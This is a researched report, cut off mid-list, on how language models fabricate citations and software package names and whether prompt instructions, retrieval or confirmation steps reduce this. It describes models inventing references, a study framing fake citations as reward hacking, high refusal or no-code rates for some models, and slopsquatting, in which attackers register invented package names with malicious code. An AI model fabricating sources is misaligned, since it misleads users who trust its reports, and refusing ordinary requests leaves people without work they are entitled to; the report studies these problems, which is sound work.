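# Whether instructions reduce fabrication by language models, and how models tell retrieved text from text they generate

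## What counts as fabricated content, and how is it counted?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Language models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, coding assistants, and many search tools. Some of their output is fabrication, meaning it presents as real something that does not exist, such as a paper, a court case, a software package, a function or a quotation. Hallucination is a broader term for any false or unsupported output, including wrong dates as well as imaginary books. Confabulation is the process that leads to fabrication, in which a model fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention, without intent to deceive. Users and developers can tell a model not to invent things, give it documents to work from, or check its output afterwards, but comparing these remedies requires some agreement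 on what to count.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines one reference that an AI system generated. The reference attributes a 2022 article in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. No such article exists, but almost every part of the reference resembles something real. Schleider has written about single-session interventions for teenagers and has co-authored work with Abel and Weisz, and volume 18 is plausible for 2022. The DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher assigns to an article, begins like the journal's genuine ones but doesn't lead to anything.

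References like this waste the time of anyone who looks for them, and they spread when other authors copy them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of 2.5 million biomedical articles for *The Lancet*. According to the University of Eastern Finland's 2026 statement on the audit, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles. Some had already reached systematic reviews that inform clinical care, and publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected articles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

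Invented software packages can do a different kind of harm, because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript, and anyone may publish to them. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces the name of one nonexistent package, "react-codeshift", to a set of 47 model-written instruction files for AI coding agents, which someone added to a public repository in October 2025. At least two of the files contained commands to run the package. The name blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and by January 2026 it had spread to 237 repositories. Eriksen registered it before anyone else did, using an empty package, and then saw between one and four downloads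 a day, which he attributes to agents following the copied instructions.

### Missing sources, unsupported claims, altered quotations

A source can exist and still fail to support what a model attributes to it. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, gives the example of an answer from Google's Gemini about US tariffs on Canada and Mexico. Gemini wrote that the tariffs applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", and cited a real White House page. That page describes the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking and doesn't mention goods containing fentanyl.

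The BBC and EBU toolkit distinguishes altered quotations from fabricated ones, a difference that matters to anyone trying to find the original wording. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article after the engineer Scott Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words attributed to him. Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, reports the journalist's explanation that he had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool for extracting quotations and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for the original. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) uses the term "fabricated quotations", but on the journalist's account they were altered, because they were based on a real statement.

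One document can contain all of these failures. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions with 1,455 entries by May 2026, lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented authorities and one false quotation in their submissions. When the court asked about the missing cases, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000.

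Each kind of failure needs a different check. Searching an index can reveal a cited source that does not exist. Someone has to read the source to catch an unsupported claim, and compare the wording to catch an altered quotation. A claim is *grounded* if a supplied document supports it, whether or not the document caused the model to write it, since the model may have been able to produce the same fact on its own.

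People also make some of these errors more often than others. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 "quotations", which in that literature means claims attributed to a source, verbatim or not. The quotations appeared between 1984 and 2022, almost all before chatbots. About 16.9% misstated the source, and 8.0% did so seriously. Medical authors have therefore long attached unsupported claims to real papers, and a model's rate of this error needs to be compared with theirs. Citations of nonexistent papers were much rarer. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and points out that such references predate language models.

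### How a model writes a reference

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Before a chatbot answers, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest question and any documents into a single sequence. Special tokens mark where the developer's instructions, the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Documents may appear inside the user's turn or under a label for the output of a search tool.

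The model then uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. This repeats with the longer sequence until the answer is complete. All the text the model can read at a given moment is its *context*. From the second token of the answer onwards, the context includes text the model has generated.

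The labels are themselves tokens, and they work only because training has taught the model to continue differently after each one. Trusted documents and the model's own guesses are in the same token sequence. Once the model has written an invented title, the authors and page numbers that follow will tend to fit it. Output tokens also carry no tag recording their origin. If a user asks whether an answer came from the attached file, the model generates its reply, a *source report*, the same way it generates everything else. Researchers who want evidence beyond these reports can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the model's internal activations.

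Without a document that contains the answer, the model has only its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can produce from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. This knowledge can be partial. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 100 computer-science references and compared them with the real records. Among references to real papers, accuracy rose with the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale). Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word. It gave correct titles and first authors at lower citation counts than it did journals and numbers.

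The form of a reference, by contrast, is easy to imitate. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that citations follow rigid templates, which a model can reproduce without having the record. The invented psychology article fits this account. Many DOIs from that journal share an opening, so it appears often in training text. The final digits belong to one article and may appear only a few times, but a model that has to complete the DOI can still write plausible digits.

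*Retrieval* means searching for documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. The model still writes its answer token by token, so it can corrupt bibliographic details while processing search results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns.

How a model responds to an instruction depends on its training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, so it continues the sentence "do not invent references" as it would any other text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared saved copies of the same models at successive stages of this process. The stages after the base model are, in order, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers; preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better; and reinforcement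 learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

How often a model cites anything differs between training stages. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, while the finished assistant did so in 76.3%. As Naboulsi also cautions, a low count of fabrications from the base model does not show that it cites accurately, because it rarely cites anything.

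### Checking whether something exists

Invented packages are easier to count, because a registry holds a complete list of its own names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) downloaded the full lists for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust as they stood on 4 March 2026, and counted a recommended name as invented if it was missing from the relevant list. Python's built-in modules, such as "os" and "json", are imported like packages but appear in no registry. Earlier evaluations had counted these as invented, which Djire and colleagues estimate inflated the Python rate by as much as 9.4 percentage points.

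The result also depends on the date of the list. A check against npm on 13 January 2026 would have shown that the name "react-codeshift" was invented. A day later, the name would have passed the same check because Eriksen had registered it. Finding a package in a registry shows that it exists, but not that it is the package the model described or that it is safe.

No complete list of papers exists, so researchers search several bibliographic indexes. They accept near matches because real references contain typing errors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, searched for each generated title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They required a text similarity of at least 0.90 and reviewed every candidate match by hand.

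Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, instead computed a score from four comparisons, each running from 0 to 1:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

A reference counts as existing if it scores 0.85 or more, and as fabricated if it scores below 0.60 or has no candidate. References with scores in between are "unresolved".

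That middle label is necessary because a search can fail when the paper doesn't exist, when the index doesn't cover it, or when the details are too garbled to match. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found 16 fabricated and 4 real. They could not settle the other 15. Counting all unresolved references as fabricated would mislabel some real papers, and counting them all as real would miss many fabricated ones. Unresolved references make up between 36% and 61% of the total, depending on the model and the prompt.

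Academic indexes do not cover US case law, so Naboulsi checks legal citations against CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and labels those without a match "unverifiable". The label is still needed when people check references by hand. The *Nature* team manually examined the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

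Researchers also disagree about how wrong a reference must be to count as fabricated. Suppose a model gives a real title with the right journal, year and a working DOI, but lists another paper's authors. Topaz and colleagues would class this reference as verifiable, since the title matches a real paper and the DOI leads to it. Under the formula above, it can score at most 0.80, which makes it unresolved. Naboulsi's rule makes it fabricated, because nobody wrote the work it now describes. Wrong authors are common. Among the references that Topaz and colleagues could verify and that named individual authors, only 51.7% had a correct author list, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

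Niimi's results show how much the fabrication rate can depend on the definition. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no existing paper. The rate is 17% if only nonexistent papers count as fabricated, and 85% if references with any invented or wrong details count too.

Fabricated references can also be counted without judging each one individually. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers. A first search matched 95.1%. After the team removed non-academic items and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and a Google Scholar lookup reduced that further. Some references had failed to match before chatbots existed, so the team treated the rate up to late 2022 as ordinary error and counted only the later excess. They estimated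 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 in the four collections they studied. This is probably low, because a title passed the Google Scholar step if several papers had cited it, and a much-copied ghost reference like the one Tay discusses could pass this way.

The counting method can greatly change the total. For PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, the statistical method gives 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit, which covered the archive's open-access part, found 4,046 over more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the audit's stricter procedure. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the team compared each reference with the record behind its claimed identifier, passed the suspicious ones through successive filters, and only then searched four indexes.

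### Denominators and coverage

A *fabrication rate* is either the share of items that are fabricated or the share of answers that contain a fabrication. The choice between them matters most when an instruction changes how much a model writes. In a hypothetical example, a model answers the same 100 questions twice, first with no instruction about sources and then with an instruction not to make them up.

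| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
| Citations | 200 | 50 |
| Fabricated citations | 40 | 10 |
| Real citations | 160 | 40 |
| Fabricated share of citations | 20% | 20% |
| Fabricated citations per answer | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The number of fabrications per answer has fallen by three quarters, but one in five references is still invented. The instruction also removed three quarters of the real references, 120 in all, so deleting three quarters of the list at random would, on average, have done as well. An instruction that helped the model tell real references from invented ones would remove a larger share of the invented ones.

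These totals do not determine the share of answers that contain at least one fabrication. The original 40 fabrications could have been in 40 different answers or in only 10. If they were in 10, and the later 10 fabrications were each in a different answer, the share would be 10% both before and after.

*Coverage* is the share of requests for which the model supplies a substantive answer or item, so a fall in coverage measures what the user loses. Fifty citations can appear in at most 50 of the 100 answers, so coverage after the instruction is at most 50%. Coverage usually falls through *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer, or to supply an item, because it does not know.

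The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. Topaz and colleagues gave models biomedical passages with one reference missing and asked them to supply it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its responses were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, fabricated in 13.0% of all responses and declined less than 3% of the time, so its rate among answered requests was at most about 13.4%. The rate across all responses is more useful to someone who would rather have no reference than a false one. The rate among answered requests is more relevant to someone deciding how far to trust a reference the model has given.

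Averaging can produce a similar effect. Djire and colleagues calculate the rate of invented packages in two ways, across all names and as an average per prompt, with an empty answer scoring zero. Suppose a model is given ten prompts, answers one with ten names, five of them invented, and leaves the other nine blank. Its pooled rate is 50%, but its average per prompt is 5%. They add a measure of usefulness to expose such cases, and an empty answer scores zero on that measure too.

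Naboulsi scores each answer as a whole. An answer scores 1 if any of its citations is fabricated or fails to support the claim, and 0 if all of them are real and support the claim or if it has none. This credits honest abstention, as Naboulsi intended, but an answer with one invented reference out of ten gets the same score as an answer that is invented throughout. The main analysis excludes answers that cite only unverifiable sources.

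Ordinary prompt changes shift these denominators substantially. Naboulsi's twelve models gave 0.87 citations per answer to a plain question and 1.48 when asked for at least two. When told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, they gave 0.46, and the share of answers with any citation was 31.9%, down from 67.7% for the plain question. A fall in fabrications after an instruction is therefore hard to interpret without both the denominator and the coverage. The same is true when the remedy is a supplied document or a later check.

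## Does telling a model not to invent citations work?

In the largest experiment on the question, telling models to admit uncertainty reduced invented citations but also removed many real ones. Asking for citations had the opposite effect. In that experiment, Naboulsi gave the same 900 questions to twelve open models and varied only the sentence or two after each question. Researchers have tested the more direct instruction, "do not invent references", much less. The one direct test on recent commercial models was too small to show whether it helps.

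### One question, four prompts

Naboulsi's questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medical literature, with 300 in each domain. In each domain, 100 questions concern well-known works and 100 concern real but obscure works, most of them cited between 2 and 49 times. The other 100 ask about works that do not exist, so they have no correct citation.

The obscure works help test whether models invent references only because they can't supply correct ones. A model is unlikely to have memorised these works, so it can hardly give a correct reference for them, just as it can't for a work that doesn't exist. If that were the only cause, the model should behave similarly in both cases. The well-known works show how often a model invents a reference when it could give a real one. All the real works date from before 2023, early enough to be in every model's training data. For the unanswerable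 questions, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and discarded any candidate close to a real work.

Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- The plain question, with nothing added.
- The question plus a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format.
- The question plus an instruction to say so plainly if the model is not certain that a source exists, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation".
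- The question plus a request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources.

The plain question gives a baseline. The request for a longer answer controls for length. Asking for citations might increase fabrication only because it makes answers longer, which leaves room for more citations.

The models belong to three families, two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family has one base model and three post-trained versions. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before generating any of the 43,200 answers, and later recorded fourteen amendments to the plan.

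### Asking for citations

Asking post-trained models for citations raised the share of answers containing a fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7%. These figures come from a statistical model that gives each domain and each kind of question equal weight. The raw shares are 39.5% and 68.9%.

The request for a longer answer also raised fabrication, but only to about 45%. Length therefore explains part of the rise, and the request for citations itself accounts for the remaining gap of about 28 percentage points. Across all twelve models, the longer answers were slightly more likely to contain a citation than the answers to the request for citations (70.2% against 66.6%), but the request for citations produced more citations per answer (1.48 against 0.97).

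That difference in the number of citations explains a good part of the effect, because one bad citation is enough to make the whole answer count as fabricated. Naboulsi tested this using odds, the share of answers with a fabrication divided by the share without. In a later analysis of fifteen models, the request multiplied the odds by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that figure to 2.28. Some of the effect remains, but a user who asks for more references can expect more invented ones simply because the answer contains more references.

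The percentages also depend on how well Naboulsi could check the citations. Under an early amendment to the plan, Naboulsi accepted any reference that an automatic search had matched to a real work. In a hand-checked sample of 20 such references, 8 were fabricated, so a language model with web search rechecked 6,852 of them. Without this correction, the rise is from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the gap between the citation request and the length request shrinks to 12.6 points. In a sample that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, about a fifth of the citations that the checking model classified as fabricated were not. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

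Requesting citations in the prompt barely changed the average fabrication rate of the four base models, which went from 11.9% to 10.1%. The rate for the first three fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. But the rate for the fourth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was added later, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi does not know why the Qwen model behaves like a post-trained one. The rate for post-trained models still rose in the larger set, from 35.2% to 74.9%. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it cannot show why training would make models so responsive to such a request.

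None of the fifteen models is commercial. In Naboulsi's pilot on one commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asking for a longer answer multiplied the odds of a fabrication by 6.25, while asking for citations multiplied them by 2.79. The finding that asking for citations matters more than asking for length may therefore not apply to every model.

Other studies confirm that models supply references when asked. *Trust, truth and transparency* put surgical questions to nine chatbots. Four gave no references unprompted, but all nine gave some on request. Responses are even more uniform when the prompt asks for a fixed number. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. They produced 8,913 of the 9,120 requested, and only one model refused one topic outright. The prompt also told them to provide only the list, so they had no place to warn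 that some items might be wrong.

Products that search the web respond differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares answers to mental health questions asked with and without the added words "List your Sources." Perplexity's average number of citations rose from 9.2 to 10.3, and that of Google's AI Overview fell from 13.4 to 12.3. Only ChatGPT's average changed much, from 27.3 to 37.2. These counts don't measure fabrication, but they suggest that a request for sources has less effect on a system that already attaches its search results.

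### Preferring uncertainty to a wrong citation

The uncertainty instruction, which cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%, also lowered the share with a fabrication. Naboulsi's appendices give the figures for base and post-trained models together:

| Share of answers with a fabrication | Plain question | Citations requested | Uncertainty preferred | Longer answer requested |
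|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure works | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| No such work | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

Averaged over the three kinds of question, the rate fell from about 34% with the plain question to about 11% with the uncertainty instruction. Among answers that cited something, it fell from about 50% to about 35%.

By the same figures, the instruction removed about two thirds of the answers with a fabrication, but also about two fifths of the answers that cited sources without a detected fabrication. Both groups would have shrunk by the same proportion if the models had dropped their citations at random, so the instruction did more than make models cite less. It worked best when there was nothing real to cite, and did little for well-known works, where the fabrication rate was already low. Even with the instruction,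 about one in three answers that cited sources contained an invented citation.

The effect on post-trained models can be estimated only roughly. Adding up the coefficients in Naboulsi's main analysis suggests that the instruction lowered the odds of a fabrication by about 30% for well-known works and about 90% for obscure and nonexistent ones. Models differed widely around these averages. In a fuller version of the analysis, a model one standard deviation from the average has odds under this instruction that are either more than triple or less than a third of what the average would predict.

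The estimate also failed when Naboulsi tried to check it on parts of the data. One check left out the citations that the checking model had judged without any apparent effort to verify them, and others used only the citations judged in one stretch of the run. None of the checks could identify the effect of the uncertainty instruction, and in one the margin of error spanned ten orders of magnitude. Naboulsi points out that such a failure is not evidence that the effect is absent.

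A further reason for caution is that a model may omit a citation without admitting that it doesn't know the answer. Naboulsi describes these models' abstention rate as near zero, so many of them probably answered the question and left out the source. Another reason is that Naboulsi did not test the instruction together with a request for citations. A user who asks for five references and warns against guessing is making two demands that can conflict.

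### Explicit bans on newer models

Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026), in *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, tested a prompt that asked for references and prohibited inventing them. In April 2026 they used three prompts to ask ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for five references on each of ten topics in endodontics, the branch of dentistry that includes root canal treatment. One prompt only asked for references, and another required them to be in PubMed. The most explicit told the model to act as an expert academic librarian and give only real, verifiable references with correct DOIs and no fabricated citations.

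Only 2 of the 300 references matched no record, one from each model. With so few fabrications, even a perfect instruction could not have measurably reduced them. Adıgüzel and Çeler also scored each reference from 0 (fabricated) to 2 (fully correct). Between the simplest and the most explicit prompt, the average score rose from 1.22 to 1.28 for ChatGPT and from 1.70 to 1.88 for Claude, but the differences between prompts were small enough to be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more, since 79.3% of Claude's references were fully correct, compared with 25.3% of ChatGPT's.

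The explicit prompt may have helped with details. With it, titles were wrong in 17% of references, compared with 24% for the simple prompt and 37% for the one that required PubMed. But that comparison treats the five references in an answer as independent, which probably makes the difference look more certain than it is. The explicit prompt also combined a role, a ban and a demand for correct DOIs, so any improvement could have come from the role or the DOI demand instead of the ban.

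No published test from 2026 appears to have tried explicit "do not invent references" wording on the strongest models available at the end of the year. Results for older models are a poor substitute, because even a single model's fabrication rate varies widely with the task. GPT-5 fabricated 1 of 150 references in the endodontics test. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which uses queries based on orthopaedic guidelines, it fabricated 195 of 2,736, or 7.1%. *GhostCite*, which covers computer science and counts a reference as fabricated if no real title closely matches it, reports 50.9% for the same model. An instruction that shows little benefit in endodontics, because there are few fabrications to prevent, might still prevent many in computer science.

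A smaller study suggests that other instructions in a prompt can work against a ban on invented citations. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents generated under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims instead, so their output still needed checking. The sample is too small to say much about any one system.

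### Constraints that invented references can satisfy

A model can follow an instruction almost perfectly while its references get worse. Zhao and colleagues gave four models without access to search 144 questions in subjects from software engineering to the humanities. For each question, the models had to write a short academic text and list its references. They produced 17,443 references in total.

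The basic prompt asked for one paragraph and exactly five references. Zhao and colleagues then changed it in four ways:

- A date window required every reference to fall within certain years. All the windows ended in 2025, and half of them spanned five years or less.
- A survey prompt asked for an overview of several approaches, with eight references.
- A non-disclosure prompt told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents.
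- A combined prompt imposed all three constraints.

The date window reduced the reliability of references more than any other single constraint. The share of Claude Sonnet's references that the checks could confirm existed fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, and its clearly fabricated share rose from 15.7% to 34.7%. GPT-4o's confirmed share fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. At most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the window, and every model still supplied about five per question, so someone who checked only the dates and the number of references would have concluded that the models had followed the instructions.

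A model can easily put a given year on a citation, but recalling a real paper from that year is much harder if few training documents mention it. *GhostCite* found that among the references 13 models generated, 27.6% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Zhao and colleagues' date window directed the models to the years covered least in their training data, and the models had no way to look papers up.

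The survey prompt had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet did better than with the basic prompt, with 47.5% of its references confirmed, while the share for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude had enough real references to draw on. The request for eight references instead of five probably doesn't fully explain Qwen's drop, because asking for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time made no consistent difference in *GhostCite*.

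The non-disclosure prompt changed little. Claude Sonnet's confirmed share fell from 38.1% to 34.9%, which could be chance. But models left out DOIs more often, which made their references harder to check, so some that the search might have confirmed ended up unresolved. The combined prompt had the worst results, with only 10.6% of Claude Sonnet's references and 0.5% of GPT-4o's confirmed.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their percentages are not a guide to current systems. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B all date from 2024, and Zhao and colleagues give no version number for Claude Sonnet. The underlying problem should persist in any model without search, because its training data ends at some date and the latest papers have had the least time to be cited. For a newer model, the difficult years would be more recent.

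### When the prompt contains a false citation

Sometimes the invented reference is already in the user's prompt, perhaps because the user copied it from an earlier chatbot answer. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, studied how an invented citation affects a model's judgement of the accompanying claim. They took true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, attached either a real or an invented citation to each, and also ran every claim without a citation. The full set has 220,564 prompts, and the comparison of all seven models uses a sample of 15,000.

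Khurana and colleagues call any factually wrong response a hallucination, so denying a true claim counts. An invented citation made this kind of error on true claims more common in every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Change from no citation, in points | Effect of an invented citation on errors about false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
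| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

The three models whose errors on true claims increased most made fewer errors on false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate on false claims fell by 6.5 points. A general shift towards disbelief would produce this pattern: if a suspicious citation makes a model more likely to reject any claim that comes with it, the model will wrongly reject more true claims and rightly reject more false ones. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which disbelief alone cannot explain. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts some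 models to check a claim more closely and leads others to accept it on authority.

Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. But some of the real citations did not suit their claims. The general knowledge claims had no academic sources, so Khurana and colleagues gave them citations from the other subjects. Invented citations also did the most harm in general knowledge, where error rates on true claims were about 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these responses may have been sensible reactions to a source that had nothing to do with the claim. Qwen3-8B, a smaller language model, graded the responses and could not look up the citations.

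Khurana and colleagues' own figures show that a true claim with an invented citation was not the worst condition for every model they tested, although they describe it that way. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.2% of false claims with no citation, compared with the 24.1% in the table, and DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse on uncited false claims. Invented citations still increased errors on true claims in all seven models, but for some models this increase is a minor part of the problem.

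An invented paper attributed to a leading journal had about the same effect as one attributed to an obscure journal. The position and form of the citation mattered more than the journal's prestige. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful in six.

These results concern mistaken judgements about a claim, and do not show whether a false citation leads a model to invent more. *GhostCite* provides limited evidence that even real citations in a prompt can contribute to new fabrications. Its prompts included example papers, and every reference that xAI's Grok 4 Fast then gave for artificial intelligence was invalid. The researchers checked these references by hand and found that the model had pieced most of them together from the examples.

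## Do instructions reduce invented packages and functions in code?

Only one experiment tested simple bans on inventing packages when a model answers ordinary coding questions. The share of invented packages fell by only one or two percentage points, and the model recommended far fewer real packages. Coding agents, which run commands as well as write code, usually broke a rule against faking a missing package. They obeyed much more often when the rule named the exact behaviour and they had a clear way to stop. For small models, supplying real package names worked better than the other methods in three of the four languages tested.

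### From an invented name to an attack

Slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes malicious code under a package name that models invent, takes little effort. Anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, the Python registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's uploads.

Several models had repeatedly suggested "huggingface-cli", a garbled version of a real package's name, so the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months, though download counts usually include automated traffic.

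*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models invent packages, with 16 models and 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026:

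| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refusals or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, now does about as well as the commercial ones. But the best rate, 3.63%, is almost the same as the best rate from 2024, 3.59%. Churilov did not test agents or models with search, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out after this experiment.

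The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers do not seem to be exploiting this on a large scale yet. About six months later, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The other registrations may be harmless, because researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

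### Two bans and a confirmation step

Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested two short instructions on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used 20,721 programming questions from Stack Overflow, each with a request for example code. One instruction told the model not to recommend web addresses or packages that cannot be successfully requested, and the other told it to avoid recommending any web addresses or packages. Li and Gao paraphrase both instructions rather than quoting them.

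They also tested a procedure with a separate confirmation step. The model first writes code and lists the packages it uses. It then answers a yes-or-no question about whether each package exists in its registry. Finally, it rewrites the code using only the packages it said exist.

| | Packages recommended | Invented | Real | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1,925 | 146 | 1,779 | 7.58% |
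| Only packages that can be requested | 1,398 | 90 | 1,308 | 6.43% |
| Avoid packages | 809 | 46 | 763 | 5.68% |
| Separate confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 1,512 | 3.63% |

Li and Gao print the first rate as 7.48%, but their counts give 7.58%.

The instruction to recommend only obtainable packages removed 38% of the invented names and 26% of the real ones. The rates differed by about one point, which could be due to chance. The instruction to avoid packages removed 68% of the invented names and 57% of the real ones. Losing some of the real names may be harmless, since a programmer can often solve a problem without an extra package, but Li and Gao did not test whether the code still worked.

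The confirmation step was much more selective, removing 61% of the invented names but only 15% of the real ones, even though the model could not check a registry. Li and Gao's explanation is that models tend to recall facts more accurately when asked about each one separately. The procedure needs an extra question for every package, and 57 invented names still reached the final code.

As with citations, what the user asks for can greatly affect how often a model invents packages. When Li and Gao asked GPT-4o-mini plain programming questions, 8.36% of the Python packages it suggested were invented. When they asked it to provide a package and example code, the rate was 37.09%.

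### Retrieval, self-refinement and greedy decoding

Other defences change what the model reads or how the software picks the model's words. Djire and colleagues compared seven such defences on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They chose small models because these invent more packages and many people run them on limited hardware.

The test had 4,000 tasks, 1,000 each for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. GPT-4o-mini wrote each task from the description of a popular package. The models had to reply with only a list of packages, so they could not express doubt. Djire and colleagues ran every combination three times.

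Three of the defences are simple enough to use with almost any open model:

- Retrieval searches an index of the registry for packages that suit the task and adds five results to the prompt.
- Self-refinement asks the model to criticise and revise its own list, up to five times.
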